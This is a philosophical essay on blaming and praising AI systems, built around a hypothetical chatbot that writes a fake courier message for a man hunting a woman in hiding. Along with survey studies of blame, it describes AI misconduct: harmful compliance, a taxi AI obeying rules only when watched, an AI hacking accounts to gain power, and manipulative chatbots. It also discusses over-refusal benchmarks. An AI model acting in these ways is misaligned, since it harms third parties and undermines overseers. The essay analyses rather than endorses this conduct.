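Blame might give the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges set this purpose aside, partly because they don't think harming a guilty party is good in itself. They also doubt that blame could harm a machine. To harm something, blame would have to cause it pain, frustrate one of its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. Current machines plausibly feel nothing, and it is unclear what their interests would be. They may have desires, but if a driverless taxi wants profit, a pedestrian who swears at it does not frustrate that desire.

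If training has given a chatbot something like a desire to please users, an angry user frustrates that desire. But few people who believe in retribution would be satisfied with an offender who was thwarted and felt nothing.

People can want to retaliate against a machine without believing that retaliation would affect it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants were willing to give up part of their own reward if the computer also got less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

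Blame also changes how people behave. Altehenger and Menges see two ways it might change a machine. The system could register complaints and pass them to a human supervisor, who alters its priorities if the complaints are justified. Or it could learn from a large collection of blaming responses and keep updating itself as new ones arrive. In some respects blame would change a machine more easily than a person, since a machine wouldn't give in to temptation after learning better, and a well-designed one wouldn't respond by blaming its accusers.

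The courier case shows why the supervisor is needed. In version A, the man got the message he wanted and has no complaint, and the woman it harmed wasn't part of the conversation. In version C, the only person likely to be angry with the model is the man it refused, so a model that learned directly from the blame it received would learn to write the message. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes a further danger in human beings, which is that people who are regularly blamed may come to care more about avoiding blame than about avoiding harm. To correct a model, a calm report to the developer would work at least as well as reproaching the chatbot.

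### Blame for other people to hear

Blame can open the kind of conversation that McKenna describes, but Altehenger and Menges doubt that current AI systems, including language models, can take part in one. They argue that language models can't explain or justify how they reached their decisions, and that it's unclear whether anyone could forgive them. But people also talk about the wrongs of slaveholders and Nazis who are long dead, and doing so may help the living get better at recognising moral reasons and at not repeating those wrongs. We could talk in the same way about a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians.

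So people can blame a machine without addressing the blame to it. In the courier case, they couldn't leave the machine out and criticise only the message, because the model writes much the same message in both versions. What went wrong in version A is that the model wrote it after the man had explained what it was for, so any discussion of the problem has to cover what the model did with that information. But people could discuss this without blaming anything, as engineers do when an alarm fails to respond to smoke.

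Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, suggest a way to use the blame that people express anyway. They are sure that AI systems can't be responsible, and they think that treating them as if they were lets institutions escape responsibility. But they regard the public's anger as evidence of what failed. Someone who says "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of transparency. Someone who says that the system overruled her points to people having lost authority they should have kept. Condemnation, as in "the system put lives at risk", suggests that the design, training or deployment allowed something that people find unacceptable. The woman's complaint is of this last kind. If the developer investigates it, the complaint has been useful, whether or not she was right to think the model callous.

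Altehenger and Menges think that blame can also still serve as protest. When we blame someone, we put it on record that the treatment was wrong, for our own sake and for the sake of others who suffered it. We can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it, so they conclude that pedestrians can protest against the car's priorities, whether or not the car understands.

The comparison with the dictator assumes that there is a claim to contradict, since he holds that his subjects don't matter and they insist that they do. According to Gogoshin, protest accounts of blame treat it as a challenge to a moral claim implicit in what someone did. If the model is incapable of regard or disregard for anyone, its message contains no such claim. But the developer's decision to release the model implies a view about how much risk to strangers is acceptable. The woman can protest against that view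 whatever the truth about the model, and the developer can admit that she is right.

Blame also shows other people what the blamer stands for, an idea Altehenger and Menges take from David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas. If you tell off a colleague for a racist joke about another colleague, the victim learns that you are on her side, and bystanders learn something about your character. They can trust this because such reactions are nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. Most blame takes place behind the offender's back, so the woman's friend can show solidarity by being furious with the chatbot.

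But a rebuke to a colleague is also informative because it carries a risk. He could make your working life unpleasant, whereas a chatbot can't, so abusing one shows little about you. The reaction would also be easier to fake if people deliberately took up blaming machines because it was supposed to be useful.

Altehenger and Menges's argument is stronger when the real culprit is out of reach and the victim needs support at once. They imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Its owner may be miles away, and a customer who objects on the spot supports the people the robot passed over in a way that a later letter to head office can't. But she could call the service disgraceful, loudly enough for the whole room to hear, without deciding whether she is blaming the robot or its owner.

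### Taking your custom elsewhere

The last function comes from Scanlon, who thinks that to blame someone is to recognise that they have damaged a relationship and to change one's attitude to them accordingly. Altehenger and Menges illustrate it with Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, imagining that his employer finds him careless in drawing up the staff plan and gives the job to somebody else. In the AI version of the case, a system is trained to treat the staff plan as more important than its other tasks. After working well for a long time, it begins to put searching the internet for bargains first, which leads to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals in the household. Its users stop relying on it and order a new one. For Altehenger and Menges this is blame, much as donors blame a charity when they give less after it misuses their money.

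Here the target has to be the machine, since users may have no complaint about the maker's other products. But it's doubtful how much of this is blame. The employer would also take the staff plan away from a butler whose eyesight was failing, and he would feel sorry for him, not disappointed in him. Users who replace a system probably feel the same whether its priorities have changed or its calendar is out of date. The difference may still matter to them in practice, because a system that puts bargains before the staff will probably put bargains before other things too. If blame is no more than replacing the system, blaming an AI is easy to defend, and even Wasserziehr, who insists that AI is only a tool, could do it. But this kind of blame does little for the woman, who had no dealings with the model that she could now change.

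### What a pro tanto reason establishes

Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a *pro tanto* reason to extend blame to AI systems, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. They don't claim that we ought to blame machines, or even that we have sufficient reason to. Their argument doesn't establish that any machine is blameworthy, and they accept that blame is fully appropriate only when it is also fitting and deserved.

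Such a modest claim isn't refuted by showing that some other kind of criticism would work as well, because if blaming a system does some good, that is still a reason to do it. But when the alternative works as well, small drawbacks can decide the matter, and one possible drawback is that blaming the machine distracts from its maker. Altehenger and Menges take this worry seriously and reply that sometimes nobody else is blameworthy, and that where somebody is, it may be better to blame only them.

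They also argue that undeserved blame is normally unfair because it hurts, and that this objection doesn't apply to machines, which blame doesn't hurt. But undeserved blame can also mislead the people doing the blaming. Suppose a village blames a miller who died two hundred years ago for a fire that a candle started. The blame can't hurt him, but the villagers will go on being careful about mills when they should be careful about candles. Similarly, people who blame a chatbot for malice it never had may learn the wrong lesson about why it wrote the message. The benefits of discussing a wrong depend on getting the facts about it roughly right.

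### Sanction or repair

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) raises the more basic problem that there may be no such thing as holding a model responsible. Dai defines holding someone responsible as acting to shape their future behaviour, for example by imposing a penalty. "Improving" a model fits this definition only trivially, and it requires us to know already how the model should behave. If the model is already as good as it could be and still does harm, there is nothing left to do.

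That last point is also true of people, so it isn't an objection to blaming models. If a patient dies although the surgeon did everything right, we don't need a way to hold the surgeon responsible. Altehenger and Menges would add that blame can be a form of protest or solidarity, without any penalty. But Dai seems right that correcting a model is different from penalising it. A mechanic who adjusts a car's brakes improves the car but doesn't hold it responsible.

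A sanction responds to something the offender did, is unwelcome to the offender, and conveys disapproval. Retraining a model meets none of these conditions clearly. The developer would retrain it even if a tester had found the fault before anyone got hurt. Retraining may change what the model wants, but it doesn't deprive the model of anything it wants, just as losing the taste for cigarettes is different from having them confiscated. It also differs from reforming a person by argument, because the model ordinarily needn't understand why it should change. A possible exception is a method Dai mentions, in which a model is trained by assessing answers against a written list of principles. If the woman's reasons for objecting went into such a list, retraining would be a little more like teaching.

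Restricting a system can come closer to a sanction. If a regulator confined Tesber, the profit-seeking taxi, to a few unprofitable streets, that would work against its goal. But Tesber obeys rules only when somebody may be watching, so the penalty would teach it to look harder for witnesses. Giving it a desire not to kill people would be much better, but that would be a repair rather than a sanction.

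Withdrawing a model mostly affects other people. OpenAI's deactivation of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack made sense as a precaution, whatever the agents deserved. A developer that has to withdraw a product loses the income from it, as a ferry company does when it loses its licence after an accident, so any sanction falls on the company. Some legal scholars have proposed deletion as capital punishment for AI, but Ungless and colleagues doubt that the public would see it as a punishment, since people don't regard being switched off as inherently harmful.

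Ungless and colleagues report surveys by Lima and others in which participants wanted to punish AI systems that had done harm, but thought punishment was unlikely to work as retribution or as a deterrent. They saw it only as a way of reforming the system, much like other feedback.

### What would we lose without blame?

Many writers fear that we will lose something important if AI systems do harm and nobody is responsible. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't be responsible and asks what we would lose. Gogoshin surveys theories of what blame and praise are for and reduces these purposes to two. One is to make people behave more responsibly, so that they do less harm, and the other is to get wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. Both come from our need to trust and cooperate with one another.

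Gogoshin argues that blame is not very good at either job. It can make recovery harder for people addicted to drugs. Someone may keep to the speed limit only to avoid a fine. Offenders who are poor or in prison often can't make amends, and then people blame them for that too. Gogoshin's main example of an alternative, taken from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota. The company once blamed and fired individual workers for mistakes on its assembly line, so workers hid small faults until they became large ones. It then began to treat each reported fault as a useful sign that something in the system needed fixing, and it became known for reliable cars. Air traffic control made a similar change, and errors fell sharply.

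On this view, machines don't threaten what we should care about, since, unlike people, they "can be readily reformed". One correction to a chatbot could protect everyone in the woman's position at once, which a human offender's remorse does not do. "Readily" may be too optimistic, because training a model on one narrow habit can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Still, this is a strong argument that we don't need to blame machines to prevent harm.

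A no-blame system is weaker on repairing harm. Retraining the model doesn't help a woman whose former partner has already found her and who now has to move again. Somebody has to pay for the move, and a fund of the kind List proposes could do so without anyone blaming the machine. She may also want recognition of what happened to her, which a no-blame system isn't designed to provide. Toyota's workers at least shared a goal with the managers who stopped blaming them, but the woman never agreed to share the risks of improving a chatbot.

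Gogoshin proposes that the people a system affects should have a say before anyone deploys it. They would need to know how often it fails and how badly, and their consent would depend on whether the system is necessary and serves the public interest. Nobody could have consulted this woman, because nobody knew the system would affect her. But organisations that shelter people in hiding could have told the developer what a message about a parcel might be for.

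## Whom do people blame when an AI system helps do harm?

Strawson began with how people respond to each other, so anyone who follows him has a reason to find out how people respond to AI systems. If nearly everybody stopped blaming a machine once they knew it was a machine, we would in practice be exempting machines much as we exempt small children. If people went on blaming it, a philosopher who thinks machines are exempt would have to explain what is wrong with that practice.

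But surveys can't show that resentment of a chatbot is fitting. People once resented supposed witches for spoiling milk, and they were wrong. Even Shoemaker, who thinks that to be blameworthy is to merit anger, doesn't think that people merit whatever anger they get. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, accept that their own experiment has this limit, but they defend running it. They argue that if many people come to blame machines, the habit will matter morally and legally even if it is mistaken, and that designers need to know how people will treat what they build.

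A rating of blame can also mean several things. Someone who gives a chatbot 60 out of 100 may think that it caused the harm, that it was careless, that it has a nasty character, or that somebody should switch it off. Ungless and colleagues describe a measure of blame for road accidents that included a question about whether the engineer deserved to be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed". A high score on that measure partly reflects support for sanctions, so readers need to know how the questions were worded to interpret the scores.

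### A robot in a potato field

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before answering questions. In Stuart and Kneer's vignette, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Participants read that Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot able to make his own decisions. The versions also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether it harmed anyone. In some, a dry season made many people ill, and in others, heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered.

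The 513 participants included in the analysis each read one version. What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on how wrong they thought the action was, and whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no significant overall difference. Later papers summarise the blame ratings differently. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe blame as relatively similar for all three, while Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, report that the robot received less.

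Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis knew that he would pollute the water, wanted to, and did so intentionally. These questions concern the quality of his will, so they come closest to attributability. The question "how much blame does Jarvis deserve?" could be about any of the three senses. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people say robots know things only in a loose sense, so they asked separately whether Jarvis knew, "knew" in quotation marks, or merely had information. This check is sensible because someone who thinks that a robot only "knew" may also only "blame" it.

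In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people, who judged AI systems, their developers and their users after an algorithm made a harmful decision. Simple explanations of the decision did not change how much participants blamed any of the three, although some scholars hope that explanations will keep blame on the people behind a machine and others fear that they will shift it to the machine. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example because it cited race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the machine. How harmful or unfair the decision seemed also had little or no effect on blame for the machine.

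Blame did depend on whether participants thought a machine was a suitable thing to blame. Those who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved, and the others didn't blame it. The evidence for this is partly qualitative. The researchers failed to change how autonomous the systems seemed, so they turned to participants' written justifications. In Strawson's terms, some people exempt machines and others don't. A middling average level of blame may therefore come from people who partly blame the machine, or from a mixture of people who blame it fully and people who don't blame it at all.

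It is harder to say what people meant when they blamed the machine. If they were responding to ill will, a racist explanation should have increased the blame on it, unless they attributed the racism to its developers. Lima and colleagues left "blame" undefined to capture ordinary intuitions, so the ratings don't show which of the three senses people had in mind.

### When the system does as it is told

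Carro and Lagnado's experiments are the most useful for the courier case, because in one version an AI system obeys a harmful instruction. Participants in the UK and the US read a story in which somebody loses money from a hacked bank account. They rated the human user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the loss, could have foreseen it and deserved blame for it. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In another, the user told it only to make money, and the AI thought of hacking by itself. In a third, the AI also chose the goal, as a way of gaining power.

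About 160 people took part in that experiment. In the next, another 160 read versions in which the human and the AI had changed places. The average ratings for blame, rounded, were:

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
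| The AI tells the human to hack accounts, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and he chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

The top row covers harmful compliance, in which the user, like the former partner in version A, chooses both the end and the means. Participants blamed the user far more than the AI, but they still gave the AI some blame.

People also didn't treat obedience as an excuse in general. A man was rated 87 for hacking accounts on an AI's instructions, while an AI was rated 47 for doing the same on a man's instructions. People didn't excuse the AI just for being an AI either, since it was rated 74 when the hacking was its own idea. Carro and Lagnado suggest that perceived autonomy explains the difference. A human who follows an instruction could have refused, so his compliance suggests that he shares the aim, whereas an AI seems compelled.

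On this explanation, participants gave the AI the kind of excuse Strawson describes, such as that somebody pushed it. The excuse is doubtful for a chatbot trained to refuse such requests. The model refuses in version C, so the man's instruction left it a choice. The experiment would be worth repeating with participants who know that the same system usually refuses.

Carro and Lagnado's participants distinguished causing harm from being to blame for it. The obedient AI averaged 62 for cause and 47 for blame, whereas the obedient human's two ratings were about equal. Participants also thought the AI was much less able than the user to foresee the loss (52 against 81), although the user had told it to hack the accounts. But the study asked only one question about blame, so a 47 could express a low opinion of the AI, some anger, or a mild wish to see it corrected.

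A further experiment added a developer who had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. When the AI was obedient, participants blamed the user most, and gave blame ratings of 78 to the developer and 49 to the AI. Across the versions of the story, adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. Participants blamed both the AI and its developer, though Wasserziehr fears that treating AI as more than a tool helps its makers avoid responsibility.

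Their judgments depended on how the AI was described, though. In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. The language model's blame was 70 and the tool's was 79. When the user had ordered the hacking, the two parts received 48 and 50, much like the AI described as a single system.

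Other experiments also find that people assign the human a good deal of responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. But people do not always blame machines less. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 participants cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. In two of their three studies, whichever of them broke a norm got more blame, and the effect was the same for human and machine. According to Carro and Lagnado, the 298 participants in Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado's *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* gave human and AI therapists broadly similar ratings for cause and blame.

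Few researchers have compared an obedient machine with one that refuses. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 54 participants with a mean age of 22 judged robots that carried out a request or refused it. They rated their trust in compliant robots at 2.84 on a seven-point scale, and in robots that refused empathically or constructively at more than 6. The researchers rightly asked about blame separately, because people can distrust something, such as a ladder, without holding it responsible in any of the three senses.

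### Where the blame goes when the machine can't take it

In American tort law, which decides who compensates whom for an injury, an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault. Some jurors may still want to blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the US to act as mock jurors, and trained them to ask whether each party had been careless, whether the harm would have happened without its conduct, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Each person judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data.

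The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks in both cases, 36 percent gave the AI some fault at least once. The 190 blamed it in about 40 percent of judgments about the manuscript and 37 percent of those about the data, but in only 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the weight-loss plan. The kidnapping is the case most like the courier message, because in both somebody uses an AI's output to deceive a victim. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it a smaller share because it could only do what the deploying company's settings allowed.

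Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI couldn't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 percent again. For the manuscript, three jurors had all assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved all 15 points to the company. Another gave the victim 12, the company 47 and the user 41, which kept their shares in the same proportions as before. The third gave the victim 25, the company 30 and the user 45, so the company's share fell by 10 points after the AI was excluded.

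Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Under a strict standard, which expects the company to absorb the whole share, this happened in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 percent). The victim's share rose in 40 of those 71. Under a looser standard, which allows everyone's share to rise in proportion, it happened in 27 percent. The looser figure is the better guide to what jurors thought, because some of the AI's share had to go somewhere. Even this figure may include jurors who simply changed their minds, since the study had no comparison group that answered the same question twice.

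In the courier case, people angry with the chatbot could easily end up blaming the sister without meaning to, because she gave out the address without checking.

"Blame" in this experiment means legal fault: falling short of reasonable care in a way that contributes to foreseeable harm. The jurors weren't judging the AI's character, reporting anger or, for the most part, deciding who should pay. In the last phase, they saw what their fault percentages would cost each party. Some read about rules with thresholds, such as one that denies a victim any compensation if he bears half the fault or more. Only 10 of 258 judgments under such rules crossed the relevant threshold, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror made what he or she called "a small adjustment", lowering a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough for him to receive some money.

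Whether blaming a machine takes blame away from people also depends on how the question is asked. Participants who rate each party on a separate scale can blame everybody heavily, as Carro and Lagnado's did with the AI and its developer. A friend who is indignant on the woman's behalf can do the same. When participants have to divide a fixed total, as a jury does, any blame they give to the machine reduces somebody else's share. *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a Scimex media release, reports research in which people blamed an AI more when they saw its mind as more human-like. The researcher sometimes encouraged this by giving the AI a name, age, height and hobby. When participants had to distribute the blame, the company got less of it. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI in the story and crediting everyday AI systems with planning or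 feelings (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11).

People distribute responsibility just as widely when a chatbot manipulates its own user. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 participants eleven conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. In the manipulative replies, the chatbot did things like falsely claim authority, agree too eagerly or pry into private matters. Participants variously held companies and developers, the model itself, or users responsible, and often said that responsibility was shared or unclear.

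With so few participants, the study shows the range of views but not how common each one is. "Responsible" could also have meant causing the manipulation, being at fault for it, or having the job of preventing it. Participants often didn't notice flattery and politeness or treated them as normal, and a few preferred the manipulative reply because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. So a survey of resentment toward chatbots would miss wrongs that victims hadn't noticed.

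### Does any experiment keep the three senses apart?

None of these researchers asked the same people all three questions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) came closest in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, which drew on Shoemaker's distinctions. Their two studies used real cases in which a program had estimated whether a defendant would reoffend if released on bail. In one study, the program or a human judge advised the court, and in the other, the program or judge made the decision. About 400 people in the US, half in each study, rated their agreement with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, including that the program or judge should justify the advice or decision, be blamed for a bad result, and compensate those harmed.

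People agreed most with the statement about justification, for programs and humans alike. They thought a human adviser should justify the advice slightly more than a program should, but they made no such distinction between human and machine decision-makers. They agreed least with the statements about blame and compensation, and again treated humans and programs similarly. Answers about blame, praise, compensation and cause tended to form one group. Answers about justification fell outside both this group and the group about tasks and authority.

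So ordinary people separate the demand for a justification from blame. That doesn't tell us whether Smith or Shoemaker is right, because a judge should be able to justify good decisions too, and Smith agrees that an answerable agent may have done nothing wrong. To test their disagreement, we would need participants who blamed the program but denied that it made sense to ask for its reasons. "Should justify" is also ambiguous, since someone may think that a court shouldn't rely on a program unless its workings are open to inspection, without thinking that the program has reasons of its own. Lima and colleagues also left out notions of responsibility based on virtue, the closest to attributability, because they thought these hard to apply to AI systems.

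Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured punishment with real money. People chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a charity got 40. Some first read advice from another person or from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Then 633 evaluators in the US could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish the chooser, who lost three points for each one spent.

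Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.3 on those who had been advised to be selfish, and 6.1 on those who had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment was the same whether the advice to be selfish came from GPT-4 or from a person. But when evaluators divided responsibility between the chooser and the adviser, they assigned more to a selfish chooser who had followed an AI than to one who had followed a person. Punishment and judgments of responsibility therefore can't be used as measures of each other. Punishment is a good measure of accountability here, but only for people, because nobody could take points from GPT-4.

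People give somewhat inconsistent answers when researchers ask about punishing the AI system itself. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that it would work as punishment, though many assigned no punishment. According to Ungless and colleagues, participants were also unwilling to give AI systems property or independence, which the researchers thought a system must have before it can be punished.

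Researchers seldom ask about anger, though it is easier to ask about than sanctions. One exception is *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, which asked participants whether they would be angry if a chatbot made a given mistake and, separately, whether they would trust it again. One participant wouldn't be angry over a single mistake but probably wouldn't use the chatbot again, a clear case of withdrawing trust without resentment. However, the question didn't specify whom people would be angry with, so those who said yes may have had the company in mind.

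Attributability has had the least attention. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people judged AI systems in general by the wrongdoing of one. This resembles a judgment of character, since people were inferring what an agent is like from what it did. But the judgment is too broad, because one company's callous chatbot is poor evidence about another's. People may instead have been forming an opinion of a technology, as they do about a make of car.

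Asking whether an AI behaved badly doesn't settle the matter either. In one scenario from *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), an AI said demoralizing things to somebody who was already feeling low. Sixteen of the 28 participants called this bad behaviour. Some said the AI had harmed the person, but more said the problem was that it wasn't properly subservient or wasn't human. By the standard of subservience, the model in version A did nothing wrong, since it gave the man exactly what he asked for.

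People may also ascribe responsibility without thinking there is much of a mind behind the act. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. They rated the AI systems low to moderate on mental agency (abilities such as planning and self-control) and very low on capacity for experience. Yet they rated the systems higher on moral agency than on mental agency. Perhaps they think a being can be responsible without much of a mind, much as Antill thinks it can be responsible without consciousness. Or perhaps they mean only that a chatbot caused the harm, as when we say frost was responsible for a burst pipe.

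## Does a model that refuses deserve praise?

In version C of the courier case, as in version A, the man tells the chatbot that the woman is hiding from him and asks for the fake message, but this time the model refuses. Anyone who would call the model callous in version A should be ready to say what the refusal shows about the model.

The refusal may not deserve much praise even if it is entirely the model's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that minor wrongs can deserve blame, while minimally decent behaviour often seems insufficient for praise. We don't usually praise a locksmith for refusing to let a stranger into someone else's house. We might admire him if he risked being sacked for refusing, but the model in version C runs no such risk. At most, we might owe it mild approval, and only if it refused for the right sort of reason.

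### Doing right by accident

Nomy Arpaly, who later developed the desire-based account of blame with Timothy Schroeder, first approached this problem through praise. In *Moral Worth* (2002), she separates whether an act is right from whether it reflects well on the person who did it. Two people may give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it. Kant's grocer charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business.

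On Arpaly's account, people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive lead to right actions every time, and the grocer's fairness still seems accidental there. Someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a good novel by accident in the same sense, because what attracts him has nothing to do with what makes it good. Reliability is therefore not enough for a model either, and one that turned away every stalker who wrote to it might deserve no praise.

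Wanting to do the right thing isn't enough to deserve praise. Arpaly's example is Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people is generally permissible but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but holds back because he wants to act rightly. He does act rightly, but Tamara's ethnicity isn't what would have made killing her wrong.

Huckleberry Finn shows that wanting to do the right thing isn't necessary to deserve praise. Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. On Arpaly's reading, he can't because he has come to see Jim as a person, although he never puts it to himself that way. During their time on the raft, he keeps noticing that Jim talks, reasons and worries much as he does, and at one point he surprises himself by apologising to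 him. Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him, so Huck deserves praise. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was merely squeamish, in which case he did something good by luck.

Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues that praise requires both a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that one is doing it. Huck lacks that knowledge. On this view, a chatbot that correctly explains why it would be wrong to help the man may seem to deserve praise more than Huck does, but only if the explanation reports something it knows and acted on, and models' explanations of their own conduct are unreliable.

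In a later article, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly suggests a way to tell the two motives apart. She imagines that a clever teacher convinces two good people that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana, who cares about doing whatever is right, starts doing it. Deirdre, who cares about people's welfare and freedom, still refuses and says she doesn't care what morality requires. Arpaly argues that at most one of these motives can make an act praiseworthy. If Diana's can, then sincerely believing you are doing right excuses you from blame. By the same logic, sincerely believing you are doing wrong should rule out praise, so Huck would deserve none.

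Training a model on written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution, might produce something like Diana or something like Deirdre. A model like Deirdre would keep protecting the woman even after losing an argument about ethics, which is also what one would want in practice.

Mistakes of fact are easier to deal with. In one of Arpaly's cases, Eve gives Sasha vitamins believing they are poison, and she earns no esteem for helping him. Likewise, if a model mistook an honest courier for a stalker and wrote the message anyway, it would deserve no credit for the harmless result. If it turned him away out of concern for a woman who doesn't exist, it would be mistaken but not callous.

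### What refusals respond to

Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest (2023) from 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe questions. A typical safe question asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, refused more than a third of the safe questions outright, while OpenAI's GPT-4 answered more than nine in ten.

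A model is in Ron's position when it refuses to explain how to stop a program because the question contains the word "kill." If the same reaction produced the refusal in version C, the refusal protected the woman by accident.

But over-refusal can also come from caution. OR-Bench (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, contains 80,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. When they used it to compare models from eight families, the models that refused toxic requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. The safest models may still be responding to danger and not just jumpy, as a more sensitive smoke alarm catches more fires but also goes off for more burnt toast. An agent that cared a great deal about women in hiding would accept turning away some honest couriers. So we can't judge whether a model lacks concern from how many harmless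 requests it refuses. We have to look at which ones it refuses, and whether a worried person might make the same mistakes. A worried person wouldn't refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

Rewording a request is another way to check whether a refusal reflects concern for the person who might be hurt, since that concern should not depend on style or language. SORRY-Bench (Xie et al., 2024) presented unsafe requests in 20 linguistic variations, including different styles and languages, and found that some variations changed how often models refused.

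The most direct evidence comes from the models' internal activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found separate activation patterns for how harmful a request is and for refusing it. When they strengthened the harmfulness pattern during a harmless request, the models treated the request as harmful. When they strengthened the refusal pattern, the models tended to refuse without changing their assessment of the request. The researchers produced these refusals artificially, but the result suggests that a model can refuse without judging that anything is wrong. It also suggests that models have something that could count as judging a request harmful, which is what matters for praise. Researchers could look for both patterns in a case like version C.

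The models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and developers have worked on reducing needless refusals, so today's refusal rates may be quite different. But a lower rate wouldn't by itself show that models have better motives for the remaining refusals.

### When the agent couldn't have done otherwise

If a developer trains a model so thoroughly that it could not have written the message, many people will feel that its refusal deserves less praise. Thomas Reid had a similar reaction to an ancient author's claim that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replied that, taken literally, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. On Reid's view, praise for such a model belongs to its developer.

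Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical Freedom*, disagrees. She holds that people who do the right thing for the right reasons are free and responsible even if they could not have done otherwise, whereas people who do wrong are responsible only if they could have. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, describes her example of a swimmer who sees a drowning child and has every reason to save it. Wolf doesn't think the swimmer would be freer, in a way worth wanting, if he were also able to let the child drown. JoJo, the dictator's son, differs because he can't see what is wrong with his cruelty and so can't do better.

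Wolf admits that the difference looks curious, but she derives it from one requirement, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons must have that ability, but when someone does wrong, we have to ask whether she has it. Wolf counts an agent as able to do something if she has the capacities it takes and nothing prevents her from using them. Her example of a blameworthy agent is Rose, a professor who watches television when she should be marking papers. Rose knows what she ought to do and nothing stops her.

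Nelkin defends a similar view and adds two arguments. The first is that it seems unfair to impose the harm of blame on people who had no chance to avoid it, whereas nobody complains of having had no chance to avoid acting well. The second starts from the principle that if you ought to refrain from something, you can refrain from it. A blameworthy person did something she ought not to have done, so she could have refrained. For a good act, the same principle implies only that the agent could do it, which is obvious because she did.

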